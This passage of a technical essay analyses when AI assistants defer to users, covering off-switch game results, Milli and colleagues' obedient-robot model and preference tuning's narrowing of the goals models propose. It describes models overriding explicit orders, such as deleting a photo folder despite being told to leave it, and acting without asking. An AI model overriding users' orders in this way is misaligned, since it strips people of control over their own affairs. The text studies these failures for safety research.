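| Free up storage | None | Yes | No | 0 |

If the previous section's dangerous stand-in, "choose the clearest pictures for the insurer", were the fourth goal on the shortlist, the value of deferring would still be 0. It mentions the insurer, but it favours deletion like the other three goals.

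The assistant can also harm the user when the true goal is on its list, if it gives that goal too little probability for the benefit of a veto to outweigh the user's expected mistakes. Suppose the user with the insurance claim mentions the full disk twice, and the assistant treats the two remarks as independent evidence. The probability of the insurance goal falls from 5 per cent to about 0.5 per cent. If asking carries no penalty and the user errs 5 per cent of the time, the veto would save 0.45 on average, but mistaken vetoes would waste 0.49. The assistant therefore deletes the pictures without asking, even though the insurance goal is still on its list.

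If the user had mentioned the claim before the deletion, the probability of the insurance goal would have recovered to 22 per cent, and the value of deferring would have risen to about 6.

Whether the goals on an assistant's list disagree depends on the action being considered, so an assistant can be careful about one action and careless about another. Suppose the three-goal assistant considers compressing the pictures to make smaller files. This is worth 8 to someone who wants storage, −4 to someone who wants good copies to share, and 0 to someone who wants to remove poor pictures. The assistant expects 2.1 from compressing at once and 3.4 from asking, so it asks, and it would still ask after including the 0.5 penalty and the 5 per cent error rate. A user who saw it check before compressing a folder could reasonably expect it to check before deleting one, but the first question would show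 only that the goals on its list disagree about compression.

### Orders that are best under no hypothesis

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies a robot that decides whether to follow a human's orders, whereas the human in the off-switch game only answers the robot's proposals. The value of each action is a weighted sum of its features, such as speed or cost. The human knows the weights, and the robot estimates them from the orders it has received so far. The robot then takes the action with the highest estimated value, even if the human ordered a different one.

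Their Lemma 1 shows that such a robot can follow an order only if the order is best under at least one of the hypotheses the robot considers possible. The robot always takes the action that is best under its estimate, so if no possible estimate makes the ordered action best, it will always choose a different one.

Milli and colleagues illustrate this with three actions that each have two features, with values of (−1, −1), (0, 0) and (1, 1). The third action is best if the two weights add up to more than zero, and the first is best if they add up to less. No choice of weights makes the middle action better than both others, so a human who orders it, perhaps for a reason that neither feature captures, will not get it.

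In the photo example, obeying the order "leave the folder as it is" has a payoff of 0 under every goal. Deleting the pictures has a payoff of 10, 6 or 8 under the three retained goals, so it beats obeying under each of them and under every weighted average of them. An assistant that worked like the robot in this model would delete the pictures however often the user repeated the order. This goes further than the result for the off-switch game, where the assistant may act without asking the user but has to respect the answer if it asks.

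The lemma needs one adjustment for short lists. In the paper, the robot's estimate can be any set of weights, including a compromise between others. An assistant with three separate goals on its list averages over them, and the average may favour an action that is second-best under each goal, such as moving the duplicates to an archive. So the assistant could follow an order that is best under none of its goals. It would still never follow an order when one alternative is better under all three, as is the case with "leave the folder as it is".

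Milli and colleagues also prove that the best possible robot follows every order if and only if the human is perfectly rational. The proof relies on the robot's posterior assigning probability only to hypotheses under which every order so far was optimal. If the order is to leave the folder alone, the three-goal assistant has no such hypothesis.

The researchers ran simulations to see how much a wrong set of hypotheses matters. In each one, the human's ten weights came from a bell curve, and at every step the human chose among ten actions with random features, making occasional mistakes (β was 2). The robot used the weights that made the human's orders so far most likely. Some robots had the correct ten features, some lacked a few of them, and others had extra features the human didn't care about.

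Milli and colleagues measured how often a robot obeyed and how much more reward it earned than a robot that followed every order. Robots with missing features obeyed less often than a robot with the correct features would have, and acting on their own judgement could leave the human worse off than blind obedience would. Robots with extra features obeyed more often than a robot with the correct features would have, but they still did better than blind obedience and eventually reached the largest possible advantage over it. The paper concludes that designers should err on the side of a more complex model. It also gives a test for missing features that uses an initial period of obedience.

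A missing feature differs somewhat from a missing goal, because a robot that lacks one feature can still consider infinitely many combinations of the others, while an assistant with a shortlist of three sentences can consider only three goals. But the result points in the same direction as the time-lapse example, in which an irrelevant goal gave the assistant a reason to ask. Extra hypotheses also have a drawback. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that a robot produces the most value when its uncertainty matches the evidence, and that adding more uncertainty strengthens its incentive to defer but makes it less useful.

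### Imperfect users and priors

Even with a complete list, the reason to defer can be slight. Neth gives the example of a digital assistant, Rob, that is considering booking an expensive hotel for its user, Alice. Rob believes the booking is worth somewhere between −10 and 90 to her, with every value equally likely. Booking at once has an expected value of 40. Asking has an expected value of 40.5, because Alice would say yes 90 per cent of the time and the booking would then be worth 45 on average. Rob does better to book without asking if the chance that her answer misrepresents what she wants is more than about 1.2 per cent.

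Alice's answer might mislead because Rob mishears it, or because she is lying or deceiving herself. Once signals can mislead, the prior determines whether Rob defers, and Rob's decision may be quite reasonable if its prior is reasonable. Neth objects that the off-switch game was attractive precisely because designers would not have to specify people's preferences correctly, and specifying the right prior is presumably just as hard. In an earlier reply to the off-switch game, summarised in MIRI's *New paper*, Carey likewise calls for guarantees that do not depend on getting an entire prior right.

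Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, add the step in which the robot learns. The human first sends a message consisting of choices between pairs of options, and the robot uses it to estimate how much the human values everything else. The robot then decides whether to replace the status quo with something new, keep the status quo, or defer. Their main results fall into four cases:

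| | Robot has no uncertainty about the human's values | Robot has uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Human never errs | Deferring is as good as the best alternative | Deferring is always optimal |
| Human sometimes errs | Deferring is never optimal | It depends on the size of the errors and the uncertainty |

If messages carry a penalty, a robot without uncertainty never defers, even to a human who never errs. The researchers simulated 1,000 users, each of whom sent 30 choices with some errors. A robot that kept only its single best estimate of the user's values never deferred. Robots that kept an approximate probability distribution sometimes deferred, and the choice among three approximations made little difference.

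"Uncertainty" in this analysis means a bell-curve belief with some spread, which always includes both good and bad outcomes. The three-goal assistant is uncertain in the everyday sense, but for deletion it belongs in the left-hand column. The model also assumes that both players know the prior and that the prior is correct, which Benavoli and colleagues say is unlikely in real applications. Under that assumption, they prove that honesty is the human's best policy. With the three-goal list, no message from the human would help, honest or not, because deletion is worth at least 6 under every goal on the list.

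The assistant's estimate of how often users err also matters, and the way designers collect data can inflate it. A follow-up paper, *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025), considers people who must pick the better of two answers they cannot compare. They may pick at random and choose differently the next time. A robot that assumes everyone can always rank the options will interpret the reversal as irrationality. If this raised the estimated error rate from 5 to 20 per cent, the four-goal assistant would still value deferring at 2.4, with no penalty for asking questions. For the three-goal assistant, the value would fall from −0.4 to −1.6.

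When a task has many steps, asking becomes more of a burden and people's answers are more likely to be wrong. Freedman and Gleave point out that a robot that asks before every small action, such as picking up a mug, would be too annoying to be useful. If each question reduces the four-goal assistant's payoff by 0.5, ten questions would use up the 5.0 that asking is worth, so it could not ask about each picture in a folder of 200. It could ask about the whole plan at once, but Freedman and Gleave expect people to make more mistakes when they judge long and complicated plans.

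Repetition also changes what a refusal means. In one of Freedman and Gleave's examples, a robot has 100 rounds and two possible actions, one worth −1 and the other worth 1. It proposes the bad one and the human tells it to shut down. To maximize the shared reward, the robot should stay on and propose the other action in the next round. Freedman and Gleave restore the incentive to shut down by giving the human a third answer, "wait", so that an order to shut down means none of the robot's remaining options is worthwhile.

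Finally, the off-switch game assumes that the human knows exactly what the action would do. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops that assumption. In its example, an assistant has file-deletion code that works on only one of two versions of an operating system. Only the user knows which version is running, and only the assistant knows which version the code is for. All four combinations are equally likely.

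| User's system | Payoff of running code for the old version | Payoff of running code for the new version |
|---|---|---|
| Old version | +3 | −5 |
| New version | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, a user with the old version should refuse, because the code is worth −1 to them on average, and a user with the new version should agree. This gives an expected payoff of 1. The expected payoff rises to 1.75 if the assistant runs code for the old version without asking and asks only about code for the new version. So it is best for the assistant not to ask in half the cases, even though the user is perfectly rational and the action might be good or bad. Garber and colleagues prove that always deferring is optimal when the assistant knows nothing relevant that the user doesn't. When the assistant does know something the user doesn't, giving the user more information can even make the assistant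 defer less.

A photo assistant usually has information the user doesn't, because it has just looked through every picture. If it asks "May I delete 212 blurred and duplicate photos?", a user with an insurance claim may agree without realising that eight of them show the ceiling. The four-goal assistant has a reason to mention those eight, but an assistant without the insurance goal doesn't, so even when a rule makes it ask, its question may not give the user the information needed to say no.

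## How preference tuning narrows the goals a model proposes

The photo example has mostly assumed that the language model proposes the insurance goal as often as users hold it, 5 per cent of the time. Assistants normally use a model that has gone through preference tuning, which makes it more likely to produce outputs that people or a reward model rate highly. This training can also concentrate a model's answers on the most typical ones. If it does the same to goal hypotheses, the model will propose the insurance goal less than 5 per cent of the time, although 5 per cent of users still hold it.

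Developers start with a base model, which has learned only to continue text from a large collection of documents. Post-training turns it into an assistant, usually in stages. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example answers. Preference tuning then uses either reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) or direct preference optimisation (DPO), which learns from pairs of better and worse answers without a separate reward model. In a last stage, developers may reward the model for correct answers to problems a computer can check, such as mathematics problems.

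### What counts as mode collapse

Mode collapse occurs when a model gives a few typical answers in place of other valid ones. Low token entropy, repeated wording and the removal of bad answers can all look like mode collapse.

Token entropy measures how unsure a model is about the next token, which is a word or part of a word. It doesn't show how many different goals the model proposes. Suppose a model always writes its hypothesis as a twelve-token sentence in which only one token, such as "storage" or "insurance", is hard to predict. With the four photo goals, that token carries 1.77 bits of entropy, so the average is only 0.15 bits per token even though the model proposes all four goals. A model that proposes only "free up storage", but phrases it in hundreds of ways, has a much higher token entropy. *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* therefore measures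 the diversity of token predictions separately from that of complete outputs, and reports that supervised and reward-based fine-tuning affect the two differently.

Repeated wording is also a poor guide to meaning. *Predicting vs. Acting* (2024) compares base and RLHF models on 80 short prompts, with 100 continuations of each, after adjusting the sampling so that both kinds of model had a similar variety of short word sequences. On average, a quarter of the RLHF outputs still shared a 25-token sequence, which is about the length of a sentence. Two goal hypotheses could share an opening that long and still name different goals. Wording can also become more varied while meaning becomes more alike. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026), a score for variety of wording in stories rose from 0.23 to 0.80 after post-training, while the average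 difference in meaning between stories fell from 0.54 to 0.20.

Training that removes bad answers reduces the diversity of a model's proposed goals but improves the list. A base model asked why someone would clean up a photo folder, for example, may produce unrelated text or suggest goals that nobody has. The lost diversity counts as mode collapse only if valid goals disappear too, so a fair test has to measure diversity among the valid answers.

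### How the objective reweights a model's answers

RLHF usually rewards a model for highly rated answers and penalises it for moving away from a reference model, which is the model as it was before this stage:

objective = average reward − β × KL(new model ‖ reference model)

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the earlier discussion of evidence. A large β keeps the new model close to the reference. (This β has nothing to do with the β that described human error in the off-switch game.) The model with the highest possible score on this objective has a simple form:

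new probability of an answer = reference probability × e^(reward ÷ β) ÷ Z

Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. For any model, the objective equals β × ln Z minus β times the divergence of that model from the one in the formula. β × ln Z is the same for every model, and the divergence is zero for the model in the formula and positive for every other, so no other model can score as high.

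GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, use this formula to work out what perfect training would produce. Z cancels when one answer's probability is divided by another's:

new odds of A over B = reference odds × e^((reward of A − reward of B) ÷ β)

If two answers are equally likely under the reference model and their rewards differ by 0.1, a commonly used β of 0.001 makes the higher-reward answer e^100 times as likely, a factor of more than 10^43. A rater's slight preference therefore makes the tuned model almost certain to give that answer. With settings like these, a model that keeps giving one answer is optimal for its training objective, so better data or more computing power would not restore the others.

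When two answers earn the same reward, training leaves their relative odds unchanged, whatever the value of β. The storage goal starts out eight times as likely as the insurance goal and stays that way. To become equally likely, the insurance goal would have to earn β × ln 8, or about 2.1β, more reward than storage. Training on this objective therefore doesn't compensate for a reference model that seldom proposes a goal. GX-Chen and colleagues also analyse a version that measures the divergence in the other direction, which many researchers expect to preserve diversity. The formula is different, but rare answers still don't become more likely relative to common ones with the same reward.

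These formulas describe the best possible result, which training may not reach. In lecture slides on RLHF, Lambert adds that the formulas hold only with a KL penalty, which some reinforcement learning on checkable problems omits.

### Why typical answers gain an advantage

Equal rewards would at least leave the insurance goal at 5 per cent. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that equally good answers do not get equal rewards, because people like text that is familiar and easy to process. They represent this typicality bias by adding a term to the reward:

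reward = true usefulness + α × ln(reference probability) + noise

The weight α says how much raters favour typical text. In the formula for the best model, the extra term becomes e^(α × ln(reference probability) ÷ β), which is the reference probability raised to the power α/β. Multiplying it by the reference probability already in the formula gives

new probability ∝ (reference probability)^(1 + α/β) × e^(true usefulness ÷ β)

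where ∝ means "proportional to". If all the answers are equally useful, the last factor drops out and only the power remains. Any α above zero makes the exponent greater than 1, which enlarges the common answers and shrinks the rare ones.

The next table applies this to the photo goals, treating each as a single answer and all four as equally useful guesses. An exponent of 2 means that α equals β. The insurance goal's square is 0.0025 and the four squares add up to 0.315, so its share is 0.0025 ÷ 0.315, or about 0.008.

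| Exponent | Storage | Tidying | Poor pictures | Insurance | Chance that 20 samples omit the insurance goal | Samples needed for a 95% chance of including it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no bias) | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.050 | 0.36 | 59 |
| 1.5 | 0.46 | 0.30 | 0.23 | 0.020 | 0.66 | 147 |
| 2 | 0.51 | 0.29 | 0.20 | 0.008 | 0.85 | 376 |
| 3 | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.001 | 0.98 | 2,557 |

With an exponent of 2, the chance that 20 samples omit a user's goal rises from 1.9 to 4.6 per cent across all users. The Good-Turing estimate would again not reveal this increase, because the expected missing mass falls. A single guess matches the user's goal 34 per cent of the time instead of 32, so a developer who scores only the model's first answer would see a slight improvement.

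Including the insurance goal in the list may not be enough either. If the assistant uses the model's proposal frequencies as its prior, it gives that goal a probability of 0.8 per cent. The value of deferring then falls from 5.0 to 0.8 when there is no penalty for asking and the user never errs. With a penalty of 0.5 for asking and a 5 per cent error rate, it falls from 3.9 to about −0.2, so the assistant deletes the pictures without asking.

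Zhang and colleagues tested for the bias using HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated answers for correctness and overall helpfulness. They took 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with the same correctness rating, and measured how probable each answer was under two base models. The more probable answer tended to get the higher helpfulness rating. They estimated α at 0.57 ± 0.07 under one base model and 0.65 ± 0.07 under the other.

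This is good evidence that raters favour typical text, but some of the estimate may reflect real quality, because the more typical of two equally correct answers can also be clearer or better organised. The exponent of 2 is an illustration and can't be derived from these figures, which refer to an answer's average log-probability per token. The formula uses the log-probability of the whole answer, and the right β depends on the scale of the rewards.

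The effect on goals also depends on how the model words them, because the exponent applies to each sentence separately. If the model spreads its 40 per cent for storage evenly over eight sentences and always words the insurance goal the same way, each sentence has a probability of 5 per cent, and squaring keeps storage eight times as likely as insurance. If it instead always words storage the same way and spreads insurance over ten sentences at 0.5 per cent each, squaring makes storage 640 times as likely. Unusual goals probably have fewer stock phrases, which would make the second case more realistic, but nobody seems to have measured this.

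### Where diversity disappears during training

*Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues, 2023) is an early, careful comparison of the training stages. The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter model to summarise Reddit posts and sampled 16 summaries of each of 500 posts. The RLHF model's summaries varied much less in wording and meaning than those of the same model after supervised fine-tuning alone. A third measure, based on how often outputs contradict or imply each other, showed no meaningful difference.

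According to the formula, a larger β should keep the model closer to its more varied starting point, but when Kirk and colleagues increased β, diversity fell further. Their early tests on general instructions showed no meaningful loss of diversity. However, they suspected that their measures, which suit short outputs, were unreliable here, so these tests neither confirm nor rule out a loss on the kind of request assistants receive.

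Karouzos and colleagues had better material in Olmo 3, a family of models whose developers released the version from every stage of training. They compared 13 versions of the 7-billion-parameter model on 15 tasks, with 16 outputs per prompt. All the versions come from one base model:

- **Think** learned from about 2.3 million worked solutions by two other models, then went through DPO and reinforcement learning on checkable problems.
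- **Instruct** started from the fine-tuned Think model and learned from a broader set of sources, then went through the same two later stages.
- **RL-Zero** went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning, with no example answers and no preference pairs.

The table shows how much of the base model's diversity of meaning each stage removed or restored, as an average over the 15 tasks.

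| Line of training | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Diversity left at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 points | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93% |

The sharpening formula covers preference tuning, but supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate example answers, caused most of the loss of diversity in both Think and Instruct. DPO reduced diversity by 23 points in Instruct but only 4 in Think, which had little left to lose. A designer who blamed preference tuning alone and switched to a model with only supervised fine-tuning would recover less diversity than expected. Supervised fine-tuning can also pass on narrowness from the models that wrote the example answers, since those models had been through post-training themselves.

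By another measure, the effective number of different outputs among 16 samples fell from about 3.4 for the base model to 1.8 for the finished models. The Think line lost the most diversity on questions with contested values (78 per cent) and on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions (79 per cent). On TruthfulQA, every model was less accurate when the most frequent of 16 answers was used instead of a single answer, because the samples agreed on the misconception. Agreement between samples is likewise weak evidence that an assistant has found the user's goal.

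Turning off the models' written reasoning barely changed the diversity of their answers, though it lowered accuracy on hard problems. The narrowing therefore seems to come from what the models learned rather than from how they reason before answering.

Karouzos and colleagues separated the loss of valid answers from the removal of errors on six tasks where a computer can check the output. They measured diversity among all 16 outputs and then among only the correct ones. When the instructions set conditions on the format, 83 per cent of the loss of diversity remained among the correct answers. The share was 57 to 64 per cent in mathematics, 38 per cent on one set of programming problems and under 10 per cent on another. A fall in diversity across all outputs can therefore come from losing valid alternatives, removing mistakes, or both.

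A request about a photo folder has no answer key, so the same calculation is hard to do for goal hypotheses. A designer could approximate it by showing users a list of goals and asking which ones someone in their position might reasonably have.

### When a model cannot recognise the other view

The narrowing described so far affects what a model says by default. The missing goals might still be available on request, for instance if a designer tells the model to consider people who keep photos as evidence. *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer, 2026) tested whether this kind of instruction keeps working.

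Their questions describe everyday decisions with two reasonable options, one for each side of a cultural value, such as individualism versus collectivism. They trained copies of three models towards one side or the other of six such values, and saved versions during training. For each saved version, they measured which option the model chose by default, whether it could answer from either side when instructed, and whether it could identify which option expressed which side.

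Early in the first pass through the data, supervised fine-tuning made the models choose the trained side on nearly all new questions. With more training, they increasingly failed to follow instructions to take the other side. DPO and RLHF, each tested on one model, had similar effects, which were worse with weaker regularisation. In most of these failures, the model could not tell which option belonged to the other side. It seldom identified that option correctly but did not choose it. When the models answered in their own words, their ability to argue for the other side lasted further into training but eventually declined too.

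This matters for scoring goals as well as proposing them. If tuning had also weakened the model's ability to infer why someone would keep nine near-identical photos, the model might score the insurance goal badly even if a designer added it by hand.

The experiment is deliberately extreme, because every training example in the basic runs favoured the same side, while a commercial model learns from many objectives at once. The damage was also reversible. Dierking and colleagues took Llama 3.1 models that had almost entirely lost the ability to match options to sides and to follow instructions, and trained them briefly on the matching. Success at both rose above 90 per cent, so the knowledge was evidently still easy to recover, although the models mostly kept their trained default.

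### How narrow finished models are

*NoveltyBench* (Zhang, Diddee and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models that people use on 1,100 prompts with many possible answers, from "List a capital city in Africa" to requests for stories, and sampled ten answers to each. A classifier grouped the answers. Two counted as different if a user who had seen one would probably benefit from seeing the other. This is close to what an assistant needs from a list of goals. The classifier agreed with human judges 79 per cent of the time.

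| Model | Different answers in ten samples | Combined score for novelty and quality (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 1B | 6.74 | 2.81 |
| Gemma 2, 2B | 5.66 | 4.63 |
| Llama 3.1, 405B | 3.20 | 3.39 |
| Gemma 2, 27B | 3.03 | 3.77 |
| GPT-4o | 2.88 | 3.27 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1.76 | 2.36 |

Eight researchers from the same institution answered 100 of the prompts, and their answers were more varied than those of most models. Larger models often gave less varied answers than smaller ones in the same family. The smallest Llama model gave the largest number of different answers but earned a low combined score, which means many of those answers were not good.

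*NoveltyBench* did not include base models, so its results show that these assistants were narrow, but not that preference tuning made them so. The models date from 2024 and early 2025. The benchmark's scores are also insensitive to the loss that matters in the photo example. Squaring makes the insurance goal six times rarer, but the average number of different goals in ten samples only falls from 3.3 to 2.9.

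Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, measured how similar answers are within and between models. They took 100 open-ended requests from real users and sampled 50 answers to each from every model. They converted each answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then scored how similar the answers were, with 1 meaning the same. In 79 per cent of cases, a model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8. Answers from different models were nearly as alike, with averages between 0.71 and 0.82, and two models sometimes produced an identical slogan.

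However, a high similarity score partly reflects the shared topic. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) found that 20 to 32 per cent of pairs of answers that expressed different ideas in response to the same request also scored above 0.8. In the original data, pairs of answers to the same request exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so some convergence remains after accounting for topic. Neither study collected answers from people, which would be needed to judge how much similarity is too much.

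Schaeffer and colleagues also re-examined the best-known example, Jiang and colleagues' report that metaphors about time fell into two clusters, "time is a river" and "time is a weaver". Of 750 responses from 15 newer models, 80.5 per cent used the river and only 13.6 per cent used the weaver, which was less common than a sculptor or a pickpocket. Many rarer images also appeared, including a glacier and a candle. Time was among the least varied of the 12 topics they tried.

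This pattern of one dominant answer and many rare ones is more hopeful than a complete collapse because the rare answers still turn up. Most rare answers came from responses that offered several metaphors at once, and 26 of the 37 images never appeared as a model's only answer. An assistant that asked for one goal at a time might never get a goal as rare as the candle image. Asking several models would help less than it seems, since the river is the dominant answer overall.

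### Evidence that collapse is not inevitable

A model can also be more varied than the people it is supposed to represent. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (Skobelev, Fithian and Han, 2026) measures, for both the model and people, how likely two independent answers to the same question are to match or, for longer outputs, how similar they are on average. It then divides the model's figure by the human one. A ratio above 1 means the model is too narrow, and a ratio below 1 means it is too varied, or over-dispersed.

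They tested four small models from the Gemma and Qwen families. On three large surveys of public opinion, three of the four had median ratios between 1.6 and 2.9, which clearly indicates narrowness. On programming problems, the ratios ranged from 0.74 to 1.64 compared with human solutions, so some models were narrower than people and others more varied. Supervised fine-tuning on human answers moved the ratios towards 1 from both directions. Imitation had caused most of the loss of diversity in Olmo 3, where the examples came from a few other models, but here it corrected the diversity because the examples came from the population the model was meant to match.

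A model can have the correct amount of variety and still propose the wrong goals. If it never proposed the insurance goal but proposed the time-lapse film 5 per cent of the time, its ratio for the photo request would be exactly 1. Skobelev and colleagues prove that the gap between the model's and the population's probability of coinciding answers is at most the square root of KL(population ‖ model), which suggests this divergence as a better target. The divergence is infinite if the model gives zero probability to an answer that anyone in the population would give, so a model that brought it close to zero could not leave out the insurance goal. Getting the divergence that low would require records of what users actually wanted, including enough of the rare cases.

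The benefits of reinforcement learning may not require losing so much diversity. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) counts how many different openings a model's solutions have, comparing their first 300 characters. The base model produced 15.6 different openings on average, and the model trained with reinforcement learning produced 3.2. A hybrid used the base model's choices but replaced a small share of them with the trained model's. It produced 9.7 and kept most of the gain in accuracy. Different openings can lead to the same solution, so these figures measure variety in wording more directly than variety in ideas.

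RL-Zero, which skips the other stages altogether, kept 93 per cent of the base model's diversity but was less accurate. It solved only 50 to 61 per cent of a set of school mathematics problems, compared with 93 per cent for Think and 80 per cent for Instruct.

A developer can also change the objective. GX-Chen and colleagues add a bonus to the reward of every good answer that the reference model seldom gives:

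bonus = β × ln(reference probability of a common good answer ÷ reference probability of this answer)

This is the extra reward that a rare answer needs to become as likely as a common one. In their experiments on language models and on models that design molecules, the change improved both quality and diversity. For the four photo goals, it would give each a probability of 25 per cent, and 20 samples would almost never omit the insurance goal. The assistant would then need another source for its prior, because only one user in twenty has an insurance claim.

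Dierking and colleagues propose a different objective, in which the developer states how often each perspective should appear and the training penalises departures from that target. They prove that every perspective in the target keeps some probability, however strongly the rest of the training disfavours it. In a preliminary test on one model, the method moved answers closer to the target. The developer has to name the perspectives in advance, so the method does not protect a goal that nobody thought of. *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (2026) proposes another change to training, while verbalized sampling is intended to recover lost variety through the prompt alone.

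### From stories and opinions to goals

A model's guesses about a user's goal resemble the outputs in these studies in the ways that matter to the theory. They are short pieces of free text, many can be reasonable for the same request, and some are far more typical than others. Preference tuning affects the whole model, so the reduced variety seen in summaries, stories, opinions and metaphors is likely to appear to some degree in these guesses too.

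The size of the effect is much harder to apply to assistants, because most of the studies collect one answer at a time, while many assistants have the model list several distinct hypotheses in a single reply. Post-training may help the model follow the instruction to make them distinct. On a test of whether outputs meet such conditions, Think succeeded 79 per cent of the time and RL-Zero 49 per cent. A base model might therefore be able to propose more unusual goals and still produce a worse list.

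Tuning could also bring a model's guesses closer to users' real goals. A base model learns from documents, where people seldom explain why they are tidying a folder, while a tuned model has also learned from examples of requests and helpful replies. If tuning raised the insurance goal from 1 to 3 per cent of the model's guesses, the model could become more likely to include the goal that matters, even as its guesses became less varied overall. The sharpening formula represents this effect with the term for true usefulness, which the photo calculation set equal for all four goals.

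*Infinite Ends from Finite Samples* compares several ways of proposing words in the word-guessing game, from crude to sophisticated, and finds that checking the proposed words against the player's moves partly makes up for poor proposals. However, that method involves no preference tuning and can add new proposals after every move.

*Do You Even Know What I Want?* (2026) comes closest to a direct test. In it, language models try to identify a person's true goals when a robot has started with a different list. The tasks include moving blocks, and the models can use answers to questions about what the person wants. The results suggest that the gap between the robot's list and the person's may affect performance more than task complexity does. Many answers also need checking for goals the person never had. The language model DeepSeek played the person, and it sometimes wrongly described the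 robot's list as complete or responded as if the robot could see the person's list.

That study does not compare a base model with its tuned version. Searches up to December 2026 found no study that does so for goal hypotheses. The claim that preference tuning makes assistants omit more of their users' goals therefore rests on the theory and on results from other kinds of text.

Researchers could test this directly, without much difficulty, on a model family such as Olmo 3. They could collect requests from people who had privately recorded their goals, ask the model from each stage of training to guess those goals, and have the same people judge which guesses matched. They would need many samples for each request, because average diversity is a poor guide to rare goals. In 500 samples, a goal with a 5 per cent chance of appearing in each would turn up about 25 times, but only about four times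 if that chance fell to 0.8 per cent.

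## Ways to get a missing goal back onto the list

If preference tuning has cut the insurance goal from 5 per cent of the model's proposals to 0.8 per cent, a designer can try to make the proposals more varied, so that the first list is more likely to include that goal. The assistant can also add goals to the list as the user says more.

### Raising the temperature

The cheapest change is to the sampling temperature, T, a setting that controls how random a model's output is. It alters the probability of every option before the model draws one:

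new probability ∝ (old probability)^(1/T)

A temperature above 1 makes rare options more likely. If tuning has squared the probabilities of the goals, as in the earlier table, a temperature of 2 takes their square root, which restores the original probabilities. A model that chose directly among the four photo goals would then propose the insurance goal 5 per cent of the time, as it did before tuning.

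But a language model chooses one token at a time from a vocabulary of many thousands, most of which would make no sense at that point. Suppose a single word decides the goal. The model gives the three common goals probabilities of 0.6, 0.25 and just under 0.15, and the insurance goal one in a million. It also gives the same one-in-a-million probability to each of 1,000 words that would produce nonsense.

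| Temperature | Three common goals | Insurance goal | Nonsense |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.9% | 0.0001% | 0.1% |
| 2 | 62% | 0.04% | 38% |
| 3 | 17% | 0.08% | 83% |
| Unlimited | 0.3% | 0.1% | 99.6% |

At an infinite temperature all 1,004 words are equally likely, so no setting can raise the insurance goal's probability above one in 1,004. Even then, the assistant would need about 3,000 samples to have a 95 per cent chance of including the goal, and nearly all of them would be nonsense. A goal with a probability of exactly zero stays at zero at every temperature.

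*Sampling More, Getting Less* (Banayeeanzade, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a study of 14 models, reports that real models have this problem. A few valid tokens take most of the probability, and the rest are scattered among invalid ones further down the ranking. Samplers often discard everything below some rank or probability, but this either loses valid tokens or keeps invalid ones, depending on how strict the cutoff is. When the researchers used a filter that let through only valid tokens for the first two steps, a score for variety of meaning reached 0.40, compared with 0.33 for the best ordinary cutoff and 0.25 for sampling without a cutoff.

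Longer answers make the trade-off worse. Banayeeanzade and colleagues prove a limit for models whose token probabilities fall by a constant factor from each rank to the next, even if every valid token ranks above every invalid one. If nearly all the output has to be valid, each point where an answer has more than one valid continuation at least halves the share of valid answers that the model effectively covers. Ten such points leave less than a thousandth. Goal hypotheses are whole sentences, so they can contain many such points, although many of the valid answers would be different wordings of the same goal.

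### Proposals from a base model

Another option is to have a base model propose the goals and a tuned model check them. *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* supports using a base model for the first step. It compared base and instruction-tuned versions of Qwen and Llama models and found that larger base models wrote more varied stories than smaller ones, while larger instruction-tuned models mostly wrote less varied ones. Asking a tuned model for several stories in one reply narrowed the gap in variety between tuned and base models but didn't close it.

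Base models also produce a lot of text that is poor or off topic. An assistant can tolerate more of this if tuning has severely narrowed the range of goals the tuned model proposes. If half of a base model's proposals are usable and 5 per cent of those are the insurance goal, the goal makes up 2.5 per cent of all proposals, and the assistant needs 119 samples for a 95 per cent chance of including it. With the tuned model, where the goal makes up 0.8 per cent of proposals, it needs 376. The base model requires fewer samples as long as more than about 16 per cent of its proposals are usable.

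The second half of the plan is less certain because heavy tuning may also make the checking model worse at recognizing unusual goals, as the results of Dierking and colleagues suggest.

### Asking for several goals and their probabilities

Verbalized sampling only requires changing the prompt. Zhang and colleagues recommend asking the model for five responses, each with a numerical probability, and telling it to sample either from the full range of possible responses or only from those with a probability below 0.10.

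Their explanation is that a model with mode collapse gives the most typical response to each prompt. If asked for one joke about coffee, the model gives the most typical joke. If asked for five jokes with their probabilities, the most typical response is a spread of jokes, similar to the spread the base model learned.

Separate evidence suggests that tuned models describe a distribution better than they sample from it. *Sample What You Say* (2026) summarises findings that these models settle on one answer when a prompt asks for a random draw, although they can state the correct probabilities in a single reply. One of the corrective prompts in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) tells the model that it has produced the digit 3 in 94.5 per cent of 200 runs. An assistant can avoid this weakness by having the model state the probabilities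 and using an ordinary random-number generator to make the draw.

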